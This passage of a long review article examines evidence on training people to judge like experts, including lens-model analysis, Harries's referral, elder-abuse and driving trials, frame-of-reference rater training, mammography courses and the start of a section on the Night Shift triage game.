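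Harries kept the lesson short because too many cues can overwhelm people. She describes an experiment on financial forecasts in which the number of cues rose to eight. 55 participants made use of the extra cues, but 29 others got worse at using them. The less accurate participants did not feel more overloaded than the rest. She calls her method feedforward, because students get the information before they judge the next cases instead of hearing afterwards how they did.

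Someone also has to decide which experts' policy to teach. The 40 therapists fell into four groups with different priorities. Harries taught the policy of nine therapists who concentrated on specialist occupational therapy, which their professional body recommended over the generic work other therapists did. Before training, the students' policies resembled those of the generic therapists. The students already agreed with some experienced practitioners, so they were not simply ignorant. The lesson moved them towards the group their profession preferred.

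### The lens model equation

Judgement analysis grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a judge sees the world only through imperfect cues. In an early example, published by Hammond in 1955, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their answers to the Rorschach inkblot test (Brunswik Society, 2025). Each psychologist's achievement was the correlation between these estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median was 0.47, which is fairly typical, as *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* reports an average of 0.42 over 43 judgement tasks.

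When researchers train novices, the criterion is usually the experts' mean judgement instead of a test score. The lens model equation then breaks down the correlation r between a novice and the experts:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- Rₑ is the correlation between the experts' judgements and the best weighted sum of the cues. It is high when a simple formula reproduces what the experts decided.
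- Rₛ is the same thing for the novice. It is high when she applies some set of weights steadily, whether or not they are the right ones.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, so it shows how well the novice's weights match the experts'.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if, for example, the novice and the experts both treat two cues as especially worrying when they occur together.

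The equation follows from regression, which splits each set of judgements into a part predicted from the cues and a remainder that does not correlate with the cues over the cases in the analysis. The novice's remainder therefore cannot correlate with the experts' predicted part, or the other way round. This leaves only two terms in the correlation between the two sets of judgements, one for the predicted parts and one for the remainders. If each set of judgements has a variance of 1, the standard deviations are Rₑ and Rₛ for the predicted parts, and √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²) for the remainders.

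Suppose a weighted sum reproduces the experts' judgements almost perfectly, with Rₑ = 0.95, and C is zero. A novice whose weights are nearly right but who applies them inconsistently might have G = 0.90 and Rₛ = 0.70. Her judgements would then correlate with the experts' at 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.60. The table shows how that correlation could improve.

| Novice | G | Rₛ | Correlation with experts |
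|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Perfect cue weights | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Steadier use of her own weights | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Both improvements | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| A formula with the experts' weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

This novice would gain less from learning the experts' weights perfectly than from applying her existing weights more steadily. A novice with badly wrong weights would gain more from learning the experts' weights. If G were 0.50, her correlation would start at 0.33 and perfect weights would double it. One reason to train people, even though a spreadsheet would do better (last row), is that a formula can only use information someone has already established. The vignettes state that a client's physical skills are poor, but with a real client an assessor has to find this out.

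A novice can have a low Rₛ even if she never contradicts herself, because a weighted sum cannot capture a strict rule such as "suspend the licence only if eyesight and vehicle handling are both poor". Researchers can test consistency directly by repeating cases. Harries, Gokalp and colleagues (2018) did this with trainee and newly qualified dietitians in *Enhanced referral prioritisation for acute adult dietetic services*. Among the 151 who completed the trial, a lesson on expert weights had a moderate effect on how well their judgements correlated with experts' (d = 0.69, where d is a difference in standard deviations) but only a small effect on consistency (d = 0.32).

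The equation also needs many cases. With seven cues and only 15 cases, a novice who rated at random would average an Rₛ² of 7/14, or 0.5, so her Rₛ would be about 0.7 by chance. The elder-abuse trial used 15 cases after training, and the driving trial had 17 cases for its 12 cues. Neither test had enough cases to separate an individual student's G from her Rₛ.

### Three randomised trials

The three main trials had the same basic design. Students judged a first set of cases online. The researchers then showed a random half of the students a lesson on the experts' policy and told the others to carry on. Both groups immediately judged a second set.

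Harries and four colleagues first tested the referral lesson in *Effectiveness of a decision-training aid on referral prioritization capacity* (2012). Trained occupational therapy students came much closer to the experts' ratings and kept the gain two weeks later, while the control group's ratings stayed poor. The number of students is uncertain, because the abstract gives a total of 165 but groups of 87 and 81, which add up to 168.

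Brunel University's *Workforce development in referral prioritisation*, an account of the research written for the UK's national assessment of universities, reports that the students' average correlation with experts rose from 0.23 to 0.58. The low starting point makes sense if the students began with the generic therapists' priorities. The document gives the effect size as both 1.19 and 1.91. Either would be large, but only 1.91 fits the other statistic it reports. Brunel University also converts the rise of 0.35 into a 35% improvement in therapists' capacity and a potential benefit for almost six million patients. This does not follow, because a correlation is not a percentage of correct decisions.

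Harries, Davies and colleagues (2014, *Educating novice practitioners to detect elder financial abuse*) randomised 154 health and social care students to a training group or a control group. The training concentrated on the type of financial problem and the older person's mental capacity, the two cues that most influenced experienced professionals. Students rated their certainty of abuse in 28 scenarios before the training and 15 after it. At the start, both groups' ratings had an average correlation of 0.45 with the experts' ratings. The correlation rose to 0.71 in the trained group and 0.55 in the control group.

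Harries and colleagues report no significant change in the control group, but their test appears to treat each group's average as if it were a single correlation. Control students improved by an average of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.28, which for 73 students is about three standard errors above zero. Some of the improvement therefore happened without any lesson, perhaps because the students became steadier with practice or the second set of scenarios was easier to put in order. The fairest estimate of what the lesson added is the difference between the two groups' gains, 0.16, which is still a moderate effect (d = 0.62).

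The driving trial used the mean signed difference from the experts' recommendations instead of a correlation. Before training, both groups of occupational therapy students were too lenient, by 0.33 points in the trained group and 0.30 in the control group. Afterwards, the trained group's average difference was −0.02 and the control group's was 0.31. The effect was again moderate (d = 0.69).

All three lessons thus brought the average student closer to the experts, but this could reflect better discrimination, a changed threshold or both.

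### Better discrimination or a lower threshold?

Harries and colleagues later reanalysed the elder-abuse trial to separate discrimination from the tendency to say "at risk". The table gives each group's average for both. A′ measures discrimination, and a negative C means a tendency to say "at risk".

| | Trained, before | Trained, after | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 67% | 85% | 69% | 69% |
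| False-alarm rate | 41% | 44% | 44% | 33% |
| A′ | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| C | −0.12 | −0.34 | −0.21 | 0.09 |

Both groups improved by the same small amount at telling abuse scenarios from the others, so the lesson doesn't explain the improvement. Its visible effect was to lower the threshold for flagging a scenario. Of the five abuse scenarios in the second set, the average trained student flagged 4.25 and the average control student 3.45. Of the ten other scenarios, they flagged 4.4 and 3.3, so training added more false alarms (1.1) than correct ones (0.8).

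The balance would probably be worse in a service where abuse is rarer. If 5% of 1,000 clients were victims, the same difference in rates would mean eight more victims found and about 105 more mistaken suspicions. This estimate overstates the problem, because every scenario in the trial described some financial concern, while most real clients would give no grounds for concern. Harries and colleagues suggest the trade-off may be preferable to leaving abuse undetected. That view is reasonable if a suspicion leads to discreet enquiries, but less so if it leads straight to an accusation.

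The control group's apparent caution may partly come from the scoring. A rating counted as a flag if it was above a limit calculated from the students' own average. The pooled limit for all students rose from 58.75 in the first set to 64.00 in the second. If the researchers used the pooled limits, a control student who gave a rating of 60 both times would have been counted as flagging the first time and passing the second. The paper also mentions limits for the separate groups, so it is not entirely clear which limits were used. With pooled limits, the comparison between the groups after training would still be fair, because both groups would have faced the same limit.

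The driving trial gave a similar result. The area under the curve rose from 0.77 to 0.81 in the trained group and from 0.78 to 0.80 in the control group, and the groups did not differ significantly before or after training. In both trials, the difference in discrimination after training has a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.05, calculated from the published standard deviations, so a large gain is unlikely but a small one is possible. The same question arises with Night Shift, a trauma triage video game that Mohan, Farris and colleagues tested on emergency doctors in *Efficacy of educational video game versus traditional educational apps*.

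The driving lesson mainly made students more willing to recommend that people stop driving. It lowered two of the three thresholds between the four recommendations. The threshold for suspending a licence instead of recommending rehabilitation fell from 1.30 to 0.84 in the trained group but rose slightly in the control group, from 1.28 to 1.34. The threshold between "unfit" and "fit" fell from −0.21 to −0.52 in the trained group, while the control group's rose to −0.05. The threshold between conditional and unrestricted driving barely changed.

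Harries and colleagues call this an appropriate bias because it improves road safety. The students were more lenient than the experts before training, so some of the added strictness was a correction. But the median trained student ended up 0.22 points stricter than the experts, and suspending a licence without good reason can take away someone's independence.

The average of −0.02 also conceals wide differences between students. Combining it with their standard deviation, which grew from 0.41 to 0.56, gives the typical distance between a student's overall leniency and the experts':

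√(0.33² + 0.41²) ≈ 0.53 before training

√(0.02² + 0.56²) ≈ 0.56 after training

By this measure, individual students were no closer to the experts' level than before. Most had become too strict. A minority remained too lenient, perhaps because they had skimmed the lesson. Part of the wider spread comes from the shorter second test, since an average over 17 cases is less stable than one over 47. The control group's standard deviation rose too, but only from 0.36 to 0.41.

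### Why the correlation rose when A′ did not

In the elder-abuse trial, the students' ratings showed a clear gain over the control group in correlation but none in A′. Both results can be right because the 2 measures use the same ratings differently. Correlation uses each rating's value on the 0 to 100 scale and isn't affected by whether a student rates high or low overall. A′ uses only whether each rating fell above or below the limit, and measures how well a student separated the scenarios the experts counted as abuse from the rest.

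In the invented example below, a scenario counts as abuse if the experts' mean rating is above 73.4, so only scenarios 5 and 6 count. The student flags any scenario she rates above 64.

| Scenario | Experts' mean | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 55 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 65 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 72 | 70 | 80 |
| 5 | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| 6 | 90 | 70 | 90 |

Her correlation with the experts rises from 0.47 to 0.85. But she flags scenarios 4, 5 and 6 both times, so her hit rate stays at 2/2, her false-alarm rate stays at 1/4 and her A′ does not change. She has learnt that scenario 1 is the least worrying and scenario 6 the most, but she was already flagging scenario 6 and not scenario 1. If she then added five points to every rating, scenario 2 would become a false alarm, but her correlation would stay at 0.85.

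The trained students may have got better at ranking the scenarios over the whole range without getting better at judging the line between abuse and no abuse. General suspicion alone could not explain the gain in correlation, so the students must have learnt something about the cues. But for borderline cases, A′ is more relevant than correlation because it depends on which side of the line a case falls.

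A′ is also the cruder measure. With only five abuse scenarios in the second set, random variation could hide real improvements. The researchers deposited the data in a public archive, so others could calculate the area under the curve from the original ratings. The driving trial partly avoided this problem by using all four recommendations for its curve, and still found no difference between the groups.

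### What students learnt about the cues

A later trial of the same method directly examined how students weighed the cues. White, Oostendorp and colleagues (2019), in *Online training improves medical students’ ability*, asked UK medical students to estimate the probability that a hospital patient would die within 72 hours. The lesson described how 14 palliative care doctors weighed seven cues. The trial's expert standard had better support than the others, because these doctors had been the most accurate of those tested earlier on real cases.

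The analysis included 135 students. After the lesson, the trained group's estimates differed from the experts' by an average of 14.5 percentage points, down from 16.5. The control group's average difference rose from 17.7 to 18.6. The table shows the standardised weights of the experts and the trained students.

| Cue | Experts | Students before | Students after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General level of functioning | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
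| Cheyne–Stokes breathing, an irregular pattern common near death | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Rapid decline in the last 24 hours | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Agitation or sedation | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Noisy respiratory secretions | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Bluish skin at the extremities | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Reduced urine output | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The students rightly stopped paying attention to urine output. But they gave too much weight to the three leading cues and almost none to noisy secretions, which the experts did use. White and colleagues suggest that the students may have applied the rules mechanically, as people do when they learn how to score well in multiple-choice exams. The median student spent 2.65 minutes on the lesson. Nearly all students reopened it at least once while judging the second set, so the result shows what they can do with the summary at hand and doesn't establish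 that they had absorbed it.

These weights also allow a rough use of the lens model. If the cues were uncorrelated, we can estimate G for the average student by multiplying the students' weights by the experts' weights, adding up the products and dividing by the lengths of both sets. The length of a set is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The estimate of G was about 0.95 before training and rose to only 0.97. The length of the students' set, which approximates Rₛ, rose from 0.56 to 0.79. In the control group it rose from 0.55 to 0.63, so the lesson probably caused most of the increase.

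By this estimate, the lesson hardly changed what the average student believed about the cues, but it made students follow those beliefs much more systematically. The estimate pools weights across the group, and individual students' initial weights may have been further from the experts'. The finding also comes from only one task. Students in the referral study started with a different policy from the experts', so there was more for the lesson to correct.

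### What the trials leave open

The test cases were new to the students but built from the same cues, at the same levels and in the same format as the practice cases. A student who memorised that misuse of a power of attorney matters more than a client's age could apply that rule directly. The trials do not show whether she would notice the misuse in a case file full of irrelevant details, or what she would do with a cue the lesson did not mention.

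In both the elder-abuse and driving studies, the researchers tested students on cases they had also used to estimate the experts' policy. The summary taught to students therefore reflected the experts' answers to the test cases. The effect is probably small, since a handful of weights cannot store many individual answers, but cases left out of the regression would have made a better test.

The results on thresholds and discrimination also depend on how the trials defined an unsafe case. Both trials classified cases by comparing them with the experts' own average. In the driving trial, a case counted as "not fit to drive" only if the experts' mean recommendation was below 2.006. If nine of ten experts recommended rehabilitation (scored 2) and the tenth allowed driving with conditions (scored 3), the mean would be 2.1 and the driver would count as fit. A student who agreed with the nine could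 then be scored as raising a false alarm. A cutoff of 2.5, halfway between unfit and fit, would have matched the decision better.

The driving trial also had uneven groups and a high dropout rate. A computerised coin toss put 120 students in the intervention group and 169 in the control group. A fair coin produces a split at least this uneven about once in 200 trials. This may have been chance, and the students who finished were similar across the groups in age, stage of study and initial scores, but the allocation may also have been faulty. Only 166 of the 289 students completed the task. Dropout was almost the same in both groups (42% and 43%), which is reassuring, but students who gave up after reading a lesson may differ from those who gave up without one. The elder-abuse trial lost nobody between its two tests because students did everything in one sitting.

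No analysis of these two trials reports results for borderline cases separately. The driving trial may have contained few such cases, given how closely the assessors agreed.

The control groups read no lesson, so part of the threshold shift could have come from reading anything that made students think harder about abuse or dangerous driving, rather than from the summary of expert policy. A control lesson that only said "experts are stricter than you are" would show how much the cue weights added. The students also got only one lesson and never learnt how the experts had judged a particular case. A student who misunderstood the summary, or tightened her threshold too far, could have repeated the mistake throughout the second set without finding out.

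## Does practice on expert-rated cases with feedback work?

The summary lessons gave students no feedback on individual cases. Most trials of case feedback have involved people who already make this kind of judgement at work, such as radiologists, eye-care professionals and doctors who examine students. The results of these trials vary more than those of the summary lessons. In some trials the raters' judgements came much closer to the experts', in others they did not, and in several the raters mainly became stricter.

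### One session from start to finish

Geller, Bogart and colleagues (2014), in *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation*, tested a self-paced DVD course for US radiologists who read screening mammograms. For each case, the radiologists saw a woman's current images next to those from an earlier examination and decided whether to recall her for more tests. If they chose to recall her, they clicked on the most important finding. They immediately learnt whether their answer was correct, then saw the images again with the important findings marked, next to a short "teaching point" in which experts explained why the case did or did not need a recall.

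The researchers chose the 40 cases from the types that radiologists had often missed or misread in an earlier test. Eighteen were cancers and 16 needed no recall. The other six were harmless, but the experts would have recalled them because cancer was likely enough to need ruling out. Trainees can learn from such cases how suspicious a case must be for the experts to recall it, which they could not work out from the eventual diagnosis.

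Trainees should write down their answer before they see the experts' answer. Edwards and colleagues interviewed 16 examiners who had watched sample videos of medical students. The examiners engaged less with a video when they already knew the panel's score (described in Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026, *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*). Writing an answer first also stops trainees from convincing themselves afterwards that they would have agreed with the experts.

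A trainer can then show a near-identical case that experts judged differently. Suppose experts would refer the woman who wants to drive after her stroke to rehabilitation. The trainee can't tell from that answer alone whether her minor scrapes, her weak eyesight or both decided it. If the next case differs only in that her eyesight is normal, and the experts let her drive with conditions, the trainee can tell that eyesight made the difference. But the contrast is less reliable if the experts barely distinguished the two cases. If their mean recommendation was 2.4 for one driver and 2.6 for the other, the trainee may learn a difference that is mostly noise. None of the trials below tested this step separately, so the argument for it is mainly logical.

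### Labels, reasons and expert discussions

A trainee who gets a case wrong and receives only the correct label has to guess whether she overlooked something in the case or saw it and considered it less serious than the experts did. If she also receives the reason for the label, she can tell which mistake she made.

*Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020) compared labels alone with labels plus a recorded expert discussion. Three retina specialists had examined 499 photographs of the back of the eye for four diseases. They disagreed about 170 photographs and took turns writing comments on each one until all three agreed or had reviewed it five times. They wrote these comments to settle the diagnosis rather than to teach.

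The researchers formed 36 pairs from the disputed photographs. For both photographs in a pair, the specialists had disagreed for the same reason and reached the same final diagnosis. Ten generalists, all certified eye-care professionals with less specialised training, labelled one photograph from each pair and then reviewed their mistakes. One group saw only the correct labels, while the other could also read the specialists' comments. Everyone then labelled the second photograph from each pair.

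Readers of the discussions strongly agreed that they understood the correct answer and could explain it to a colleague in 49% of the cases they reviewed, compared with 17.5% in the other group. They also more often intended to change how they labelled in future (55% of cases against 41%), but they were no more likely to agree with the answer key.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller. For retinal artery occlusion, a blockage of the blood supply to the retina, accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points among generalists who read discussions and by 1.7 among those who saw only labels. The groups did not differ on the other three diseases. Running four tests at the 5% level gives up to a 19% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁴). The analysis also compared pairs of photographs instead of people, so one group may have contained quicker learners. The study is therefore better evidence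 that discussions help people understand an answer than that they help people get the next case right. It had no untrained group, so it does not show how much people learned from the labels alone.

Readers of the discussions also became less confident and found the second set harder, the opposite of what Schaekermann and colleagues had predicted. One explanation they offer is that the label-only group never found out how contentious the cases were. Lower confidence may be appropriate on photographs that three specialists had disagreed on, especially if an unsure rater can refer the case to someone else.

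In their comments, the generalists described two different lessons. One had missed some laser scars and planned to look for them more carefully. Another had seen the same sign of high blood pressure as the specialists but decided to be "more conservative" about diagnosing it. Looking more carefully should make a rater better at telling which cases have scars, while being more conservative changes how much evidence the rater needs before making a diagnosis.

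Not every discussion was useful. Generalists gave mixed ratings to one that was full of vague, uncertain language and to another that was a single comment. Trainers who want to reuse expert discussions may need to ask the experts to write down their reasons more fully.

### Learning alone or in a group

Geller and colleagues also tested a live version of the mammography course. Radiologists spent eight hours in a classroom with two experts and worked through the same 40 cases on their own computers. After each case, the instructor projected the group's anonymous answers, explained the correct one and took questions. If many radiologists had recalled a patient for a harmless finding, the instructor discussed why an expert would or would not have done so.

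The researchers randomised 119 radiologists to the DVD, the seminar or a control group, and 102 finished. All three groups received reports on their test performance. The trained radiologists later received 110 new mammograms to read. All but one radiologist received them between three and nine months after the training. The experts would have recalled 29 of the women, and 15 had cancer.

Those who used the DVD became better than the control group at finding the lesions that experts would recall (sensitivity), with an odds ratio of 1.34 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.81). Their specificity, the share of the remaining cases that they correctly left alone, did not change significantly. The seminar provided richer, more expensive feedback but had worse results. Its group's gain in sensitivity did not differ from the control group's, and their specificity was lower, with an odds ratio of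 0.80 (0.64 to 1.00). Radiologists who could not attend the seminar were randomly reassigned to the other two groups, so the comparison was not fully randomised.

In mammography, radiologists' judgements can also be checked against outcomes, because doctors eventually find out who had cancer. The DVD brought radiologists' judgements closer to the experts', but sensitivity to actual cancers did not visibly improve in any group. The test included only 15 cancers, so a modest gain would have been hard to detect.

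The paper's most striking figure is less convincing than it looks. When DVD users recalled a case, the odds that the experts would have recalled it too were nearly double those in the control group (odds ratio 1.94). These odds are the number of correct recalls divided by the number of mistaken ones. Given the odds ratio for sensitivity, correct recalls can have risen by at most 34%, so mistaken ones would have had to fall by at least 30%. A fall that large should have improved specificity, unless it came mostly from fewer clicks in the wrong place. Control radiologists were also the most likely to improve on this measure, although the differences between groups were not significant.

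Other mammography studies also found better sensitivity after training. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists in Vietnam detected more masses with spiky or star-shaped edges after using a training set with immediate feedback. Radiology Business reports in *Additional training helps radiologists interpret screening mammograms* that a review of 18 training studies found better sensitivity in every test-set study that measured it, and better specificity in 75%. These counts don't show how large the gains were. Some of the gains in sensitivity may also come from a lower threshold for calling a mammogram abnormal, which would help explain why specificity improved less often.

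### Frame-of-reference training

Many programmes for assessors use frame-of-reference training, in which raters learn a shared standard from rated examples. The trainer first explains the dimensions of the task and what good and bad performance looks like on each. Trainees then rate examples, usually on video, compare their ratings with the experts' or with each other's, and discuss the differences. *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024) traces the method to a 1981 proposal by Bernardin and Buckley, who wanted an alternative to rater error training. That training warns raters about common errors, and it had given inconsistent results. A warning against leniency, for example, can lead a rater to mark everybody down, even those who deserve a high mark.

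*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) is a meta-analysis of frame-of-reference training and three other methods. It treated accuracy as a separate outcome from leniency and from halo (the tendency to let one impression colour every score). *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated that analysis with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate.

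Those reviews concern performance appraisal, mostly of people at work. Results from medical education are weaker. Thampy and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of training for examiners in simulated clinical examinations, where examiners score students on tasks such as taking a history. Nearly all the programmes that tried to align examiners' scoring used frame-of-reference methods. Some studies found modest gains in accuracy or agreement, others found little change, and several found that examiners became stricter. Only one study looked at examiners' behaviour as well as their scoring. It reported that trained examiners prompted students less, but gave no numbers.

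The largest trial in the review, by Yeates and colleagues, involved 171 examiners from 12 medical schools. In a 35-minute session, the trained group watched an excellent and a borderline student discuss asthma treatment, then received the agreed scores with explanations and discussed them. Both groups then scored two new videos of the same task, one scripted to be borderline and the other good. Training improved accuracy on the borderline performance but not overall, and it reduced the variation among examiners with outlying scores.

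This is the most direct evidence available on borderline cases, but the borderline result was a secondary outcome, so it may be due to chance. The test also closely resembled the training, since the examiners had just discussed another borderline student doing the same task.

### Stricter but not more accurate

In *Effects of a rater training on rating accuracy in a physical examination*, Weitz, Vinzentius and colleagues (2014) tested frame-of-reference training in a real examination at a German medical school. Each third-year student had ten minutes to examine a volunteer from head to toe, and a doctor graded the student. The researchers randomly chose 11 of the 21 doctors for a 90-minute training session a few days before the examination. They watched four videos of students at different levels and graded seven aspects of each performance. They read out their grades, and those whose grades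 differed most had to justify them. After the discussion, the moderator pointed out the faults in each performance.

Three observers later graded recordings of 218 of the examinations, and the median of their grades served as the standard. The trained doctors graded more strictly than the untrained ones, which brought their average closer to the observers'. But their individual grades were no closer, with an estimated effect on accuracy of −0.09 (standard error 0.20). As in the driving trial, errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

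Ten of the 11 trained doctors said they felt more secure in their judgement, although they were no more accurate. Students graded by trained doctors were more likely to think their grade was wrong, probably because it was lower.

*Can Rater Training Improve the Quality and Accuracy of Workplace-Based Assessment* (Kogan, Dine and colleagues, 2023) reports a US trial that randomly assigned 94 doctors who teach residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) to rater training or a control group. The training began in person and continued online. Before and after it, participants watched ten scripted videos of residents with patients, wrote comments and judged how much supervision each resident would need. Among the 77 who finished, the trained doctors judged supervision correctly 58.1% of the time and the control doctors 49.7%, a difference of less than one correct judgement per doctor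 over ten videos.

Trained doctors also wrote more specific comments. They made an average of 6.14 accurate observations and 3.53 inaccurate ones, compared with 4.33 and 2.41 in the control group. Training therefore increased the number of observations but not the share that were accurate, which was 63% in the trained group and 64% in the control group. Kogan and colleagues say that inappropriate strictness reduced the benefit.

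Weitz and colleagues describe a trial by Holmboe and colleagues in which a four-day course made doctors rate more strictly. They also describe a shorter course, tested by Cook and colleagues, that had no effect on accuracy or agreement. In a study that Thampy and colleagues review, three days of training led examiners to mark many "excellent" performances as average. The content of the feedback may be partly responsible for this strictness. A moderator who points out the faults in each video teaches people to look for faults, and they may then find them in good performances too. A trainer could check for this by including acceptable cases that look suspicious and explaining why the experts accepted them.

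### Novices with a written rule

Intensive training produced its largest gains on a task with detailed instructions. Researchers who review medical trials use the Cochrane risk of bias tool to judge whether a trial's design could have distorted its results, and they rate each possible source of bias as low, high or unclear. In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability of the Cochrane risk*, da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017) randomised four physical therapy doctoral students who had never used the tool. All four heard a one-hour lecture. Two also received standardised instructions and practised on ten articles, and an experienced rater discussed their answers with them after the fifth and the tenth. The whole training took about eight hours.

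Each pair then rated 56 trials of physical therapy for knee pain. The students worked separately before agreeing on a joint answer, which the researchers compared with the joint answer of two experienced raters. The table gives some of the resulting weighted kappas, a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement.

| Comparison | Minimal training | Intensive training |
|---|---|---|
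| With experienced raters, lowest item | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| With experienced raters, highest item | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Between the two students, lowest item | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Between the two students, highest item | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Agreement with the experienced raters improved most on missing outcome data (by 0.52) and allocation concealment (by 0.30). Allocation concealment means keeping recruiters from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. In 75% of the trials, the published article gave too little information to judge it. The instructions included decision rules that the students could apply even when reporting was poor.

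The intensively trained students agreed perfectly with each other about whether the people measuring outcomes knew who had received which treatment, but their kappa with the experienced raters on the same item was only 0.41. They had learnt a consistent rule, but it often gave a different answer from the experts'. A manager who checked only agreement among the trained raters would have missed this.

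The trial had only one pair of students in each group, so it cannot separate the effect of training from differences between individuals. The small p-values reflect the number of articles (56), not the number of students (four). The trial also cannot separate the effect of practice from that of instructions, because the intensive group used the same standardised instructions as the experienced raters, while the minimal group received only general reading material. Much of the gain might have come from sharing those instructions.

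A similar doubt applies to *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* (Frey-Vogel, Dzara and colleagues, 2024). Six doctors learnt to score residents' teaching in a three-hour frame-of-reference workshop, and the intraclass correlation between their scores rose from 0.04 to 0.64. The study had no control group, the doctors received a guidebook as well as practice, and the researchers had already rewritten items that nobody could score objectively.

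### Why the results differ

The trials do not favour longer courses, although the unsuccessful programmes may have been too short. In an early trial by Newble and colleagues, which Thampy and colleagues summarise, 18 examiners received either no training, half an hour or two and a half hours, and neither course significantly improved agreement. However, Watari and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, found a gain among physical therapists after two 90-minute online discussions. *Assessment in competency-based medical education for anesthesiology*, a review, recommends at least 8 to 12 hours of intensive training, whereas *Successful implementation of a rater training program for medical students* concludes that a few practice videos are enough for students who rate simulated emergencies.

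| Trial | Raters | Training time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeates and colleagues | 171 examiners | 35 minutes | No overall gain, but better on a borderline performance |
| Weitz and colleagues | 21 doctors | 90 minutes | Stricter, no more accurate |
| Newble and colleagues | 18 examiners | 30 minutes or 2.5 hours | No significant gain in agreement |
| Watari and colleagues | 36 physical therapists | 3 hours | More accurate |
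| da Costa and colleagues | 4 students | About 8 hours | Closer to experienced raters |
| Geller and colleagues, seminar | Radiologists | 8 hours | More false alarms, no clear gain in sensitivity |

These trials differ in many ways, so training time might still matter within any one of them. But if an organisation's raters have not improved after 90 minutes, it has little reason to expect a full day of the same training to work.

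A poor standard can also hide a real improvement. Two of the three observers in the German trial were fifth-year students, who tended to agree with each other, so they largely determined the middle grade. The third, a faculty member, matched the middle grade in only 30% of cases. If training cuts the typical size of a doctor's errors from 0.5 to 0.3 of a grade, and the standard has its own independent errors of 0.5, the typical gap between doctor and standard falls from √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 to √(0.3² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.58. A 40% improvement then looks like an 18% improvement, which a trial with 21 doctors could easily miss. In the risk of bias trial, the standard probably had the opposite effect, favouring the intensively trained students because they followed the same instructions as the experienced raters.

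Giving reasons with the expert's label helps less than one might expect. The retina study suggests that reasons help people understand a label, but doctors in the German trial heard plenty of reasons and became no more accurate. Radiologists in the seminar could question the experts, yet they did worse than those who only read short explanations. Some of the examiners whom Edwards and colleagues interviewed dismissed the panel's score because they found its justification unconvincing.

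Experienced raters may be harder to change because their habits are settled. The two studies with the largest gains in agreement trained people who were new to the instrument, while Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity* found no significant effect of frame-of-reference training on 47 surgeons who rated suturing and knot-tying. But experience did not predict accuracy in the German trial, and about 60% of the radiologists in the mammography trial had been reading mammograms for more than ten years.

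How much a rater gains from training may depend more on her accuracy beforehand than on her years of experience. Watari and colleagues divided both the trained and the control group into more and less accurate raters. Training helped the less accurate raters but not those whose kappa was already around 0.8. People with low scores tend to improve on a second test anyway, but comparing them with a control group with similarly low scores accounts for that. Kogan and colleagues also suspect that the least skilled raters benefit most. An organisation with a limited budget could therefore test all its raters first and train only those who are far from the standard.

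Finally, easy test cases leave little room for improvement. Holmboe and colleagues used videos scripted at three levels of competence, and both groups of doctors could already tell the levels apart well before training. When a test mixes easy and borderline cases, the easy ones dilute any gain on the borderline ones. Suppose 20 of 100 cases are borderline, and training raises agreement with experts on these from 60% to 75%. If agreement on the other 80 stays at 95%, overall agreement rises only from 88% to 91%. This could explain why the trial by Yeates and colleagues found a benefit for the borderline student but none overall. In another study in the review, by Byrne and colleagues, examiners were less accurate on borderline performances than on excellent ones, so they had more room to improve on the borderline ones.

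However, difficult test cases do not guarantee a gain. The specialists had disagreed about every photograph in the retina study. The generalists who read the specialists' discussions were 61% accurate on diabetic eye disease and 64% accurate on damage from high blood pressure, both at the start and at the end. Several complained of blurred images, in which a generalist may not see the detail the specialists were discussing.

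## Do the gains last and reach real decisions?

Most trials so far tested people soon after training, on cases written or filmed for the study. A good result does not show that raters will still judge more like the experts weeks or months later. It is only partial evidence that they will do so on new cases, because the test cases usually resemble the training cases. It also gives no direct evidence that training affects decisions at work, where someone's licence or treatment is at stake.

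A trial can show that gains last without showing that they carry over to real decisions. The referral trial tested students again after two weeks and the mammography trial tested radiologists months after training, but no patient's care depended on their answers.

Deepika Mohan, a trauma surgeon at the University of Pittsburgh, and several teams of colleagues have studied all three with Night Shift, a video game that teaches emergency doctors which injured patients to transfer to a trauma centre.

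### How the game teaches

About half of severely injured patients in the United States arrive first at a hospital that is not a trauma centre, where a doctor has to transfer, admit or discharge them. American College of Surgeons guidelines recommend transferring patients with severe injuries, but between 55% and 80% of them stay where they are, according to *Serious games may improve physician heuristics in trauma triage* (Mohan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2018). Keeping a severely injured patient is a missed transfer (undertriage), and moving someone with only minor injuries is an unnecessary transfer (overtriage).

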